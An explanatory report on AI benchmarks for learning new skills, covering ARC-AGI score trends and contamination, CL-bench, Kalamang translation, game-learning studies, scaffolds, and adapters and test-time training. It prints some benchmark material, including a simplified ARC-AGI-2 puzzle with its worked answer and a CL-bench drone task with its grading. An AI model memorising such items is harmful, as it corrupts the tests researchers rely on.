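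Keeping the test secret prevents this, but the scores still reveal something about the hidden puzzles. The 100 private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, stayed the same through four competitions between 2020 and 2024, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. If a team changes how its program handles symmetrical grids and its score rises by one point, the team learns that a hidden puzzle probably involves symmetry. One such hint helps little, but with thousands of them, developers can tune a program to those 100 puzzles.

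It is also hard to keep test puzzles secret when the model runs on a company's servers, because testers have to send the puzzles there. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, therefore has a "semi-private" set of 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for commercial models and a fully private set of 120 for its competition.

A public puzzle can make a secret test puzzle less new if both use the same rule. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes a collection of programs called re-arc, which produces unlimited new examples of the rules in ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. Another project, BARC, had a language model write more programs of this kind. A model trained on their output may see one rule thousands of times, and a secret test puzzle that uses that rule is then only another example of it.

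### The ARC puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a first attempt to measure intelligence the way he had proposed, by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle typically has two to five demonstrations, each a pair of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then receives a new input grid and has two tries at producing the output. The puzzles assume only what small children know, such as that objects persist, how to count a few things, and what symmetry looks like.

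In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key to the colours of other shapes. Here is a simplified version.

| Grid | Key | Grey shapes in the input | Colours in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Red rectangle with one hole, blue with two | Two holes; one hole | Blue; red |
| Second demonstration | Green with one hole, red with two, blue with three | Three holes; one hole | Blue; green |
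| Test | Blue with one hole, green with two | One hole; two holes | ? |

A shape with one hole turns red in the first demonstration and green in the second, so one hole doesn't always mean red. A rule that fits both is to find the rectangle with the same number of holes and copy its colour, so the answer is blue, then green. Chollet and colleagues reported in 2025 that symbols whose meaning is fixed only within a puzzle were a major challenge for leading AI systems. Other puzzles in the set combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and place each one in the hole that has its shape.

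People find these puzzles manageable but not trivial. In supervised sessions between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 volunteers succeeded in 62 percent of 13,405 attempts, with a median time of 2.3 minutes. They received a fee plus 5 dollars for each correct task. The 62 percent covers candidate puzzles, many of which Chollet and colleagues later dropped, although it is often cited as the human score on ARC-AGI-2. On the puzzles they kept, people solved 66 percent of the test grids they attempted, or 75 percent when the results are grouped by puzzle.

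Each puzzle in the final test sets of ARC-AGI-2 had to be solved by at least two people to be included, and between 2 and 10 people tried each one. People can therefore solve all of ARC-AGI-2 in the sense that somebody solved each puzzle, but a typical person would score well below 100 percent.

### From 3 percent to 95.8 percent

ARC-AGI-1 remained largely unsolved for about five years. The winner of the 2020 competition solved 20 percent of the private puzzles. Together, that year's entries solved 49 percent, mostly by brute force, trying enormous numbers of short programs until one reproduced the demonstrations. This can work because, as the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes, most of the puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning. Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score rose to only about 34 percent.

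In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 88 percent on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. The version OpenAI released scored 53 percent at its medium setting. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 3 percent, and Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5 percent as noise.

The later scores in the table come from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) and ARC Prize's *Results*. The last cost is from an ARC Prize announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

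| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 (medium) | 3.0% | |
| Late 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold from the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | |
| September 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 | 95.0% | |
| November 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | $0.50 |

On a set of 120 puzzles, a score of 95.8 percent is about 115 puzzles, one more than GPT-6 solved. A difference this small means little because a model's results can change from run to run. In *PotARCin* (2026), which retests models on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

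### New rules or familiar ones

The rise from 3 to 95.8 percent is far too large to be noise. Either models have become much better at working out new rules from a few demonstrations, or training on similar puzzles has made the rules familiar.

There is good evidence that the puzzles are somewhat familiar to models. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, it presented the puzzles as arrays of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. They believe that such training now helps models on the secret puzzles, because those are too similar to the public ones. They can't tell how large the effect is, or whether any company intended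 it.

ARC Prize publishes a set of puzzles for training, so training on them isn't cheating. *PotARCin* cites reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 trained on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, and says other leading models probably did too.

Small specialised models give some idea of how much practice alone can achieve. In Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a model with 75 million weights, trained from scratch only on ARC data, solved about 76 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles but only about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 competition, NVARC, trained a model of at most 4 billion weights on 3.26 million samples and scored 24 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Practice with the format was not enough for these models to score highly on ARC-AGI-2. However, a leading company can generate far more puzzles and train a far larger model on them,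 so the results don't rule out practice as the main cause of the later scores.

Some of the puzzles can be solved without any earlier training. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built it to favor rules with short descriptions, but it can't have learned any of the rules beforehand.

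The two explanations also conflict less than they seem to, because practice can narrow the search for a rule without supplying the rule. Suppose each demonstration eliminates 99 out of every 100 wrong rules. A solver that starts with a trillion possible rules still has about a million left after three demonstrations. Another solver has learned from earlier puzzles to consider only a million likely rules, so it has about one wrong rule left besides the right one and will usually succeed if it gets two attempts. This is task recognition if the solver had already stored the million rules, and task learning if it builds them while solving the puzzle, using parts such as counting and recolouring.

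A test that separates these cases needs puzzles whose parts, or ways of combining them, are unlike anything public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a result from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on data from that genre, though the test can't identify what data Anthropic used. This is only one result, and the games call for exploration as well as reasoning. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, also uses interactive games.

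*Continual-ARC* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It uses a private set of rules, and after three demonstrations Claude Opus 5.5 solved each one at least three-quarters of the time. But *Continual-ARC* included a rule only if the model met this threshold, which it used in place of a check by human testers. The result therefore shows that the model can solve private rules of this sort, but not how many it would fail. *PotARCin* also includes a set of new puzzles, which its creators place between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. Because the set is public, it will be a fair test mainly for models that finished training before it appeared.

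A more decisive experiment would test the same model on two secret sets of puzzles that people find equally hard, one in the style of the public puzzles and one deliberately unlike them. Equal scores would suggest that models can learn new rules in general, while a large gap would suggest that they depend on familiarity. For now, leading models can most plausibly work out unpublished rules from a few demonstrations when the format and the parts are familiar. The ARC scores are much weaker evidence that they can work out rules with unfamiliar parts.

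### Learning from an unfamiliar text

Grid puzzles require almost no knowledge, so they can't show whether a model can learn a new subject. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests this with Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia that has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The researchers gave language models a word list, a small collection of translated sentences and material from a Kalamang grammar book, then had them translate new sentences.

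Each translation was scored from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shared with a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The models had evidently learned a good deal, but these scores don't show whether they learned it by reading the grammar.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested that conclusion in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* A grammar book contains both explanations and many translated example sentences, and they tested the two separately. Almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences. Fine-tuning an ordinary translation model on paired sentences worked about as well as giving a language model the book. So the models did use new information from the prompt, but they relied mostly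 on the translated examples and hardly applied the grammar rules.

CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released in February, covers many more kinds of text. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, which are documents or collections of material averaging about 10,000 tokens. Experts made the content new by inventing it, by altering real facts and definitions, or by choosing very recent or obscure material. One context describes the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents, and the model has to apply it to new cases. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work on average.

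In one task, the context is the manual for software that controls a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants to send hazardous cargo in gusting wind and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the airspace request that the manual requires, the drone's number and its destination. The model met two of the four requirements, so it failed the task.

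Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which solved an average of 17.2 percent of the tasks. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent, while the newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1 percent. Models did worst on tasks that required discovering a pattern in data or reasoning within a simulated environment, of which GPT-5.1 solved 18.1 percent. This is compatible with the Kalamang result, in which examples helped and explanations didn't, because a translated sentence contains words that the model can reuse directly, whereas a table of measurements doesn't include the law behind it.

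These low scores are partly due to strict marking. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and failing one fails the whole task. If every task had 17 independent requirements, a model would have to meet each requirement 96 percent of the time to solve half the tasks. GPT-5.1 also serves as the judge. Human checkers found its judgments more than 90 percent accurate, which is good but too low to support strong conclusions from small differences between models.

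*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) examined the failures. In its runs, GPT-5.1 solved 22.55 percent of the tasks but met 76 percent of the individual requirements, so most failures were near misses. The paper divides the requirements into content (what the answer states) and specifications (the local rules it has to follow). If a log is missing an event number, for instance, noticing the gap is content, and printing the exact warning that the manual prescribes is a specification. Specifications made up 55.4 percent of all requirements and content 22.6 percent, and the rest were unclear.

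Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5 percent of the specifications to the task or its context, which counters the suspicion that the models were failing on the graders' hidden preferences. The figure doesn't cover the other requirements. Only 23.3 percent of the specifications could be inferred from the user's question alone, so a model that retrieves only passages relevant to the question will miss many of them. Twelve existing methods, including several for retrieving or reorganising the text, improved the score by less than one point or lowered it.

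To check that CL-bench's content was new, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts and found that a model solved less than 1 percent of the tasks. But even an expert on the subject would fail most tasks without knowing which warning to print or what order to follow. The result therefore shows that the model needs the contexts, but it doesn't show that all the knowledge in them is new to the model.

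When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the specifications before answering, then check its draft against the list and repair it, the score rose to 28.14 percent. The lists covered 94.4 percent of the specifications that the graders used. The model can therefore find nearly all the specifications when told to look for them, but it still fails most tasks, which suggests it has trouble applying what it has read. When the lists came from other tasks, the score fell below its original level, so the gain didn't come simply from more checking.

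In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a similar gain by having models write study notes. One copy of the model writes practice questions about the document, another tries to answer them, a third marks the answers, and further copies turn the mistakes into notes. Adding these notes to the prompt raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1 to 25.8 percent, with no change to the model's weights. More rounds did not always help, because the questions became more extreme and the notes too specialised. The method therefore retests the notes from all rounds on a mix of easy and hard questions to choose which to use.

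All these CL-bench scores come from models released by the end of 2025 or soon after. Gemini 3 Pro solved 15.8 percent of CL-bench and scored 31 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Google's models passed 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 within a year, so the leading models of late 2026 may do much better on CL-bench too. But CL-bench's tasks are now public, so a higher score from a newer model would need the same scrutiny as the ARC scores. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a follow-up that adds 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities, where the model has to piece together what it needs from material that wasn't written as a manual.

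## Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it, compared with people

A player starting an unfamiliar game has no examples to study, unlike someone working on a grid puzzle or reading a grammar book. The player has to learn by acting, such as pulling a lever to see what it does. Games are therefore a good way to measure sample efficiency, which here means the skill gained per action. If two agents each finish 9 mazes out of 10, but one bumps into a dozen walls along the way and the other into a thousand, their scores are equal even though the first learned far faster.

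Chollet designed his definition of intelligence to capture this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks depart from both. His full formula measures knowledge by the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it. In simplified form it is

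intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two people become equally good at a new card game, one after 5 hands and the other after 50. The faster learner may have played a similar game for years, which adds to the prior knowledge in the denominator, so she isn't necessarily more intelligent by this measure. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real person or model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. So a practical test has to hold some terms roughly constant and count the others.

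### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of games that measures experience by the number of actions taken. Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo an action and click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and the designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and unlike them.

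The designers recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with ten people on each. As with ARC-AGI-2, a game qualified only if at least two people solved it, which here meant finishing every level. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The scoring compares the agent's actions with those of the people who finished the same level. If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the agent used, the level's score is

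*S* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

and an unfinished level scores zero. (The formula as printed squares the ratio after capping it, but the accompanying text sets the maximum at 115 percent.)

Suppose five people finish a level, in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions. The baseline is the median, 20. An agent that needs 40 actions scores (20/40)², or 25 percent. One that needs 25 scores 64 percent, and one that needs 10 gets the maximum of 115 percent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline at launch was the second-best result among the ten players. Under that rule, the baseline here would be 17, and the agent that needed 40 actions would score 18 percent.

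Later levels count for more in a game's score. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an agent that matches people on the first four and fails the last gets 10/15, or 67 percent. Extra efficiency on early levels can't make up for an unfinished one, because the score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished.

Because the ratio is squared, a system that tries everything gets a low score. In a 2025 preview with three hidden games, the winning entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58 percent. It was a small network that learned which actions would change the screen and used this to guide its exploration. The score counts only moves made in the game, so a model can reason for an hour between two moves, or simulate a thousand moves in its own code, without lowering its score.

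### From below 1 percent to 100

The four leading models tested at launch scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent under the revised rules. A model that finished only the first level of a handful of the 55 games in the test set, at human pace, would score 0.5 percent. The scores were low because the models made almost no progress in the games, not because they solved them slowly.

The table shows the later results. The July figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The figures for the last two models were released by ARC Prize on December 4 and are reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In November, Zvi Mowshowitz had given a figure of 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

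| 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79%, later 81.2% | |

The two scaffolds differ in what they keep from one move to the next. The standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model writes in its reply and discards the reasoning behind its last move. The adapted scaffold keeps that reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every reasoning setting with the adapted scaffold, and between 17.5 and 62.7 percent at the same settings with the standard one.

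ARC Prize reports both scores. It holds that a future general AI should manage with the standard scaffold, which also allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. But the adapted score seems better for measuring how much a model learns per action, because the standard score also depends on how well the model takes notes. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only a sticky note to go by would also do worse, even if she were not a slow learner. The adapted scaffold contains no information about the games.

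In the adapted scaffold, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. These are launch-day figures, and ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). The comparison also slightly favors Astra, because people received a fee plus 5 dollars for each game they solved and so had no financial reason to save moves. However, people cost much less, at about 13 dollars per attempted game before bonuses, compared with roughly 340 for Astra.

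ARC Prize observed that a leading model usually either works out a game's mechanics and then plays about as efficiently as a person, or makes no progress. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even once they could solve the games. The nearly all-or-nothing pattern helps explain how scores could rise so fast.

Practice on similar games may also explain some of the rise. The Decoder points out that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on such games, because it developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The same is true of every later model in the table. This practice would help less because the hidden games differ from the public ones, but it could still teach a model to explore, test its guesses and look for a goal.

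### How much the scaffold contributes

The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weights were the same in all three tests. It scored 13.3 percent on the 25 public games in the standard scaffold. OpenAI got 38.3 percent, apparently on the same games, by keeping the model's reasoning between moves and condensing old context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In a scaffold called Tycho, the model scored 100 percent and finished all 183 levels.

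In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) describe a system that saves every screen and move in files that the agent can search with code. Tycho also gives the agent a workspace for notes and programs, which lasts from level to level within a game. The agent can write a simulator there, a Python program that predicts what each action will do, and use it to plan before making a real move.

Lehmann and colleagues tested what the simulator adds by running Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games in four versions of the scaffold, with the same budget for each.

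| Who writes the simulator | Score | Levels finished, of 183 | Next screen predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1 | 157 | |
| The playing agent | 85.4 | 162 | 13.9% |
| A second agent, when the player asks | 88.5 | 166 | 16.2% |
| A second agent, automatically after a wrong prediction | 83.1 | 162 | 88.1% |

The simulator helped, but not by much. The best version with a simulator beat the one without by 9.4 points, and that lead didn't depend on any single game. Each version had only one run, so luck could account for some of the lead. The three versions with simulators scored too close together to rank with confidence.

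In the last row, automatic repair produced simulators that predicted the next screen far more accurately, yet the agent finished fewer levels than when it could ask for help as needed. One reason is that a simulator can predict every movement correctly and still have the wrong rule for winning. Another is that the automatic version called the second agent 1,192 times, compared with 147, and five of its games ended because it ran out of calls to the model. It is hard to tell from this whether the extra accuracy was of little use or just took too many calls to achieve.

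The difference is much larger outside the matched comparison. Even without a simulator, Opus 4.8 scored 79 percent in Tycho, while its official score was 1.5 percent, according to Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. We can't credit all of this difference to Tycho's memory and workspace, because the official score comes from the harder hidden games, and Lehmann and colleagues had used five of the public games while developing the scaffold. But the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, which use the same games, suggest that the memory and workspace account for much of it.

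A scaffold can also include its designers' knowledge of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that a team at Duke University built after studying three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. A high score on public games is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will play new ones. Astra's 99.9 percent is stronger evidence because it comes from hidden games and a scaffold that adds only memory.

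### Steps to a first win

In May 2026, when official ARC-AGI-3 scores were still below 1 percent, *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reported that reasoning models learn new games at close to human speed. The study used recordings of 32 adults who had each learned six simple video games in a brain scanner. The games involve tasks such as pushing obstacles, fetching a key or avoiding a pursuer, and players have to discover the rules as they play. Botos and colleagues then had eight open models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families play the same games.

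Their main measure was the number of steps a player takes before first winning a level. They compared each system's distribution of steps with the human distribution on a logarithmic scale, where a distance of 0 means the two are identical.

| Player | Distance from people | Share of levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 75% |
| The eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% |
| EMPA, a program with built-in knowledge of game rules | 0.49 | 64% |
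| Double DQN, a trial-and-error learner | 3.07 | 28% |

Double DQN is an older kind of game-playing system that starts with almost no knowledge and learns by adjusting its weights as it plays. It needed orders of magnitude more steps than people. EfficientZero, a newer system that learns to predict the game and plans ahead, was no closer to people, at 3.22. The reasoning models learned each game entirely in context.

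"Human speed" here refers to the number of steps to a first win, which counts only the levels a player wins, so a model that wins only easy levels can look fast. The best model solved 65 percent of levels and the weakest solved 11 percent. People also had only 60 seconds per level, while the models had no time limit. After a first win, people repeated it in a median of 32 steps, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some of the smaller models replayed their first winning route exactly, even after writing down a shorter one.

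Models did this well here but scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 because the conditions here were much easier. Botos and colleagues gave the models a text description of each screen, with every object's colour and position, whereas ARC-AGI-3 supplies a grid of 4,096 cells. Their prompt described in general terms how such games work and offered hints on discovering rules. The models could reread the whole conversation, including their own reasoning at every step. The games were probably more familiar too, since one is called Zelda and another Lemmings, though the models weren't told the names of the objects.

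Of these differences, memory has the best evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both improved so much when they kept their reasoning. But memory can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38 percent that way and needed Tycho's records and tools to score higher.

### Whether the models could make out the screen

A person sees shapes on a screen at once, whereas a language model may have to reconstruct them from rows of numbers. If a player can't tell which cells form a door, its poor scores may reveal nothing about how well it learns. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3.

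Models can have serious trouble with vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test made up of tasks that nobody can do at a glance, such as tracing one rope through a tangle or counting the patches on a cloth that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1 percent on its 85 items, while GPT-5.5 got 10.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5 percent. Letting agents write and run their own image-processing code raised scores to between 24.7 and 50.6 percent, but the code often failed on realistic images and the agents didn't notice.

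ActiveVision uses photorealistic pictures, though, while an ARC-AGI-3 screen is an exact grid that code can read without error. The two tests also rank the models differently. GPT-5.5 did better than Fable 5 on ActiveVision but scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3, where Anthropic's Fable-class models scored about 20 percent. Two models are too few to settle the question, but this isn't what we'd expect if the same visual weakness explained both scores.

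The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's review of replays from 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The models often noticed correctly what an action had changed nearby, but then drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked or mistook it for a game they already knew. Sometimes they finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next. The replays suggest that the models had trouble working out the game rather than seeing the screen, because a model that couldn't make out the screen wouldn't have noticed what its actions changed.

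The scaffolds provide further evidence. Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97 percent on one game once it had a suitable strategy, so it must have been able to read that screen well enough. Astra's gain from 62.7 to 99.9 percent came from better memory, with no improvement in its vision. In the spring of 2026, misreading the screen probably made models waste some moves, and it may have made them lose whole games where the shapes were intricate. A direct test would give one model the same ARC-AGI-3 games twice, once as grids and once as lists of objects.

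### Counting everything that came before

The count of actions starts when the game begins, so it leaves out what the players learned beforehand. According to Margondai and colleagues, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, or between 100 billion and a trillion words. Reading 100 billion words aloud at 150 words a minute, day and night, would take well over a thousand years.

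A common objection is that few-shot ability depends on earlier training. A model that works out a game in 20 moves has already read more than any person could in a lifetime, so calling it a fast learner is misleading, as it would be for a retired chess champion who quickly picks up a new opening. In Chollet's formula, the denominator includes whatever part of that reading is relevant to the task, as well as the model's actions in ARC-AGI-3, which are only the last and smallest part of its experience.

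A model's training text counts in the formula whether it is treated as experience or as prior knowledge, because the formula adds the two together. The usual objection to counting it is that people don't start from nothing either. Evolution has equipped them to expect that objects persist and that some things move on purpose, and ARC-AGI-3 relies on this knowledge. On this view, pretraining is the model's equivalent of evolution, so the fair comparison is between a trained model and a newborn child, with the training text treated as prior knowledge.

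The stronger version of the reply is that evolution's contribution should be counted too. Genes can pass on at most roughly 750 megabytes, since the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most two bits. A hundred billion words take up roughly 600 gigabytes, so by this measure a child inherits far less than a model reads. The measure is crude, because much of the text is repetitive or irrelevant to any given task, and because the child's 100 million words leave out everything it sees and touches. The adults in the brain scanner also had decades of experience, very likely including some video games.

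In *Reason to Play*, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65 percent of the levels and EMPA solved 64 percent, although they started with very different knowledge. DeepSeek had trained on an enormous amount of text, little of it about these games. EMPA was not trained on any text, but its designers had given it the language in which the games' rules are written, so it only had to work out which of the possible rules applied.

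Discounting DeepSeek's result because of its earlier training on text would mean discounting EMPA's too, since EMPA also had a head start. That head start was tiny but fitted these games almost perfectly, and EMPA's designers supplied it, much as evolution supplies a child's. The objection is right that quick learning depends on a head start, but this is true of every quick learner in the study. Double DQN, which had almost none, learned slowly.

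EMPA can't represent a game whose rules fall outside its language, let alone a card game or a translation exercise, whereas DeepSeek could attempt all of these with the same weights. Chollet's definition averages over a range of tasks for this reason, and a large amount of training seems less excessive when it serves thousands of tasks. But that still doesn't make a model as efficient as a child, who also learns to do many things.

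It can also be hard to tell when one system has started with more knowledge than another. On the leaderboard in Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, a run by Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and one by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2 percent. The leaderboard labels the Gemini run "seeded" from GPT-5.6 and the GPT-5.6 run "cold". Presumably Gemini started with something GPT-5.6 had already worked out, which would mean that only GPT-5.6 had to discover the rules. The GPT-5.6 run took about 1,100 more actions than the Gemini run.

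The most direct way to remove a model's advantage from extensive training is to train it on no more text than a child gets. Margondai and colleagues, citing work by Warstadt and colleagues, report that even systems designed for such small amounts of text rarely match models trained on much more. Limited training can go further on grid puzzles, which need little knowledge. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Nobody has yet found a way to build into language models whatever lets children learn language from 100 million words. Children may inherit it, or it may come from years of seeing and handling the things the words refer to, and experiments with text alone can't show which.

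## Keeping what has been learned

An agent that has just worked out an ARC-AGI-3 game may play it more efficiently than most people. But its weights haven't changed, so if someone deletes the conversation and the agent's files, it has to work the game out again from the beginning. A person who learned the game would probably still know how to play it a month later.

To keep what it learns, a system has to store it somewhere that outlasts the conversation. The simplest place is a collection of text files. These may contain notes on past work or "skills", which are reusable instructions, sometimes with code, that the system loads when they are relevant to a task.

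A second place is a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Suppose one layer's weights form a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves *W* alone and trains two thin tables, *B* with 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows. Their product has the same shape as *W*, so the layer can use

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

(leaving out a fixed scaling factor). *B* and *A* together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as *W*. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The third place is the main weights, which a developer can change by training them directly or by adding *BA* to *W* permanently.

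| Where the lesson is stored | Cost | Capacity | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and skill files | Cheap to write, but the model has to read them again each time | Almost unlimited on disk, but only a little fits in the prompt | The notes are wrong, or the model doesn't find or apply them |
| An adapter | A short training run, after which it adds little to the cost of use | Limited by its small size | It suits one task and harms others |
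| The main weights | A training run, then retesting of everything the model could do before | The largest of the three | Damage to older abilities that is hard to find and undo |

### Training for a single puzzle

An adapter can also be temporary. Test-time training updates a model's weights on the task at hand. Suppose, for example, that an ARC puzzle has three demonstrations, each showing coloured blocks dropping to the bottom of the grid.

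1. A program makes practice puzzles out of the demonstrations. It hides the output of one demonstration and keeps the other two as examples, which gives three practice puzzles, or six if the order of the examples counts. Flipping, rotating or recolouring a whole puzzle gives many more. In an upside-down version the blocks rise to the top, which is a different rule but an equally consistent one.
2. A short training run fits a new adapter to these practice puzzles, whose answers are all known.
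3. The adapted model solves the real test grid in several flipped and rotated versions. The program reverses the flips and rotations and submits the two most common answers.
4. The program discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle with the original model.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues tried this on ARC-AGI-1 in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), with at most 250 practice puzzles for each real one. The extra training raised the score of a model with a billion weights, which had already trained on artificial puzzles, from 5 to 29 percent on 80 public puzzles. The demonstrations were in the prompt with and without the extra training, so they evidently contained information that the small model couldn't use from the prompt alone. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53 percent on the full public validation set. Those scores are now far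 behind the leaders.

Without the flips and recolourings in its practice material, the model solved 55 percent fewer puzzles. It solved 24 percent fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter, although sharing helped on a separate set of language tasks. Learning one task can therefore help or harm performance on another, even when the model trains on all of them together.

### A model that writes its own study material

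In test-time training, people decide how to make the practice material, but in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) at MIT let the model decide. Their method, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A short training run on this list updates the weights through an adapter, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without having it in the prompt. In the outer loop, the model writes five lists for each passage, and the researchers train it to write more like the one that led to the best answers, so it gets better at writing material it can learn from.

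The table gives the percentage of questions that a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly without the passage.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

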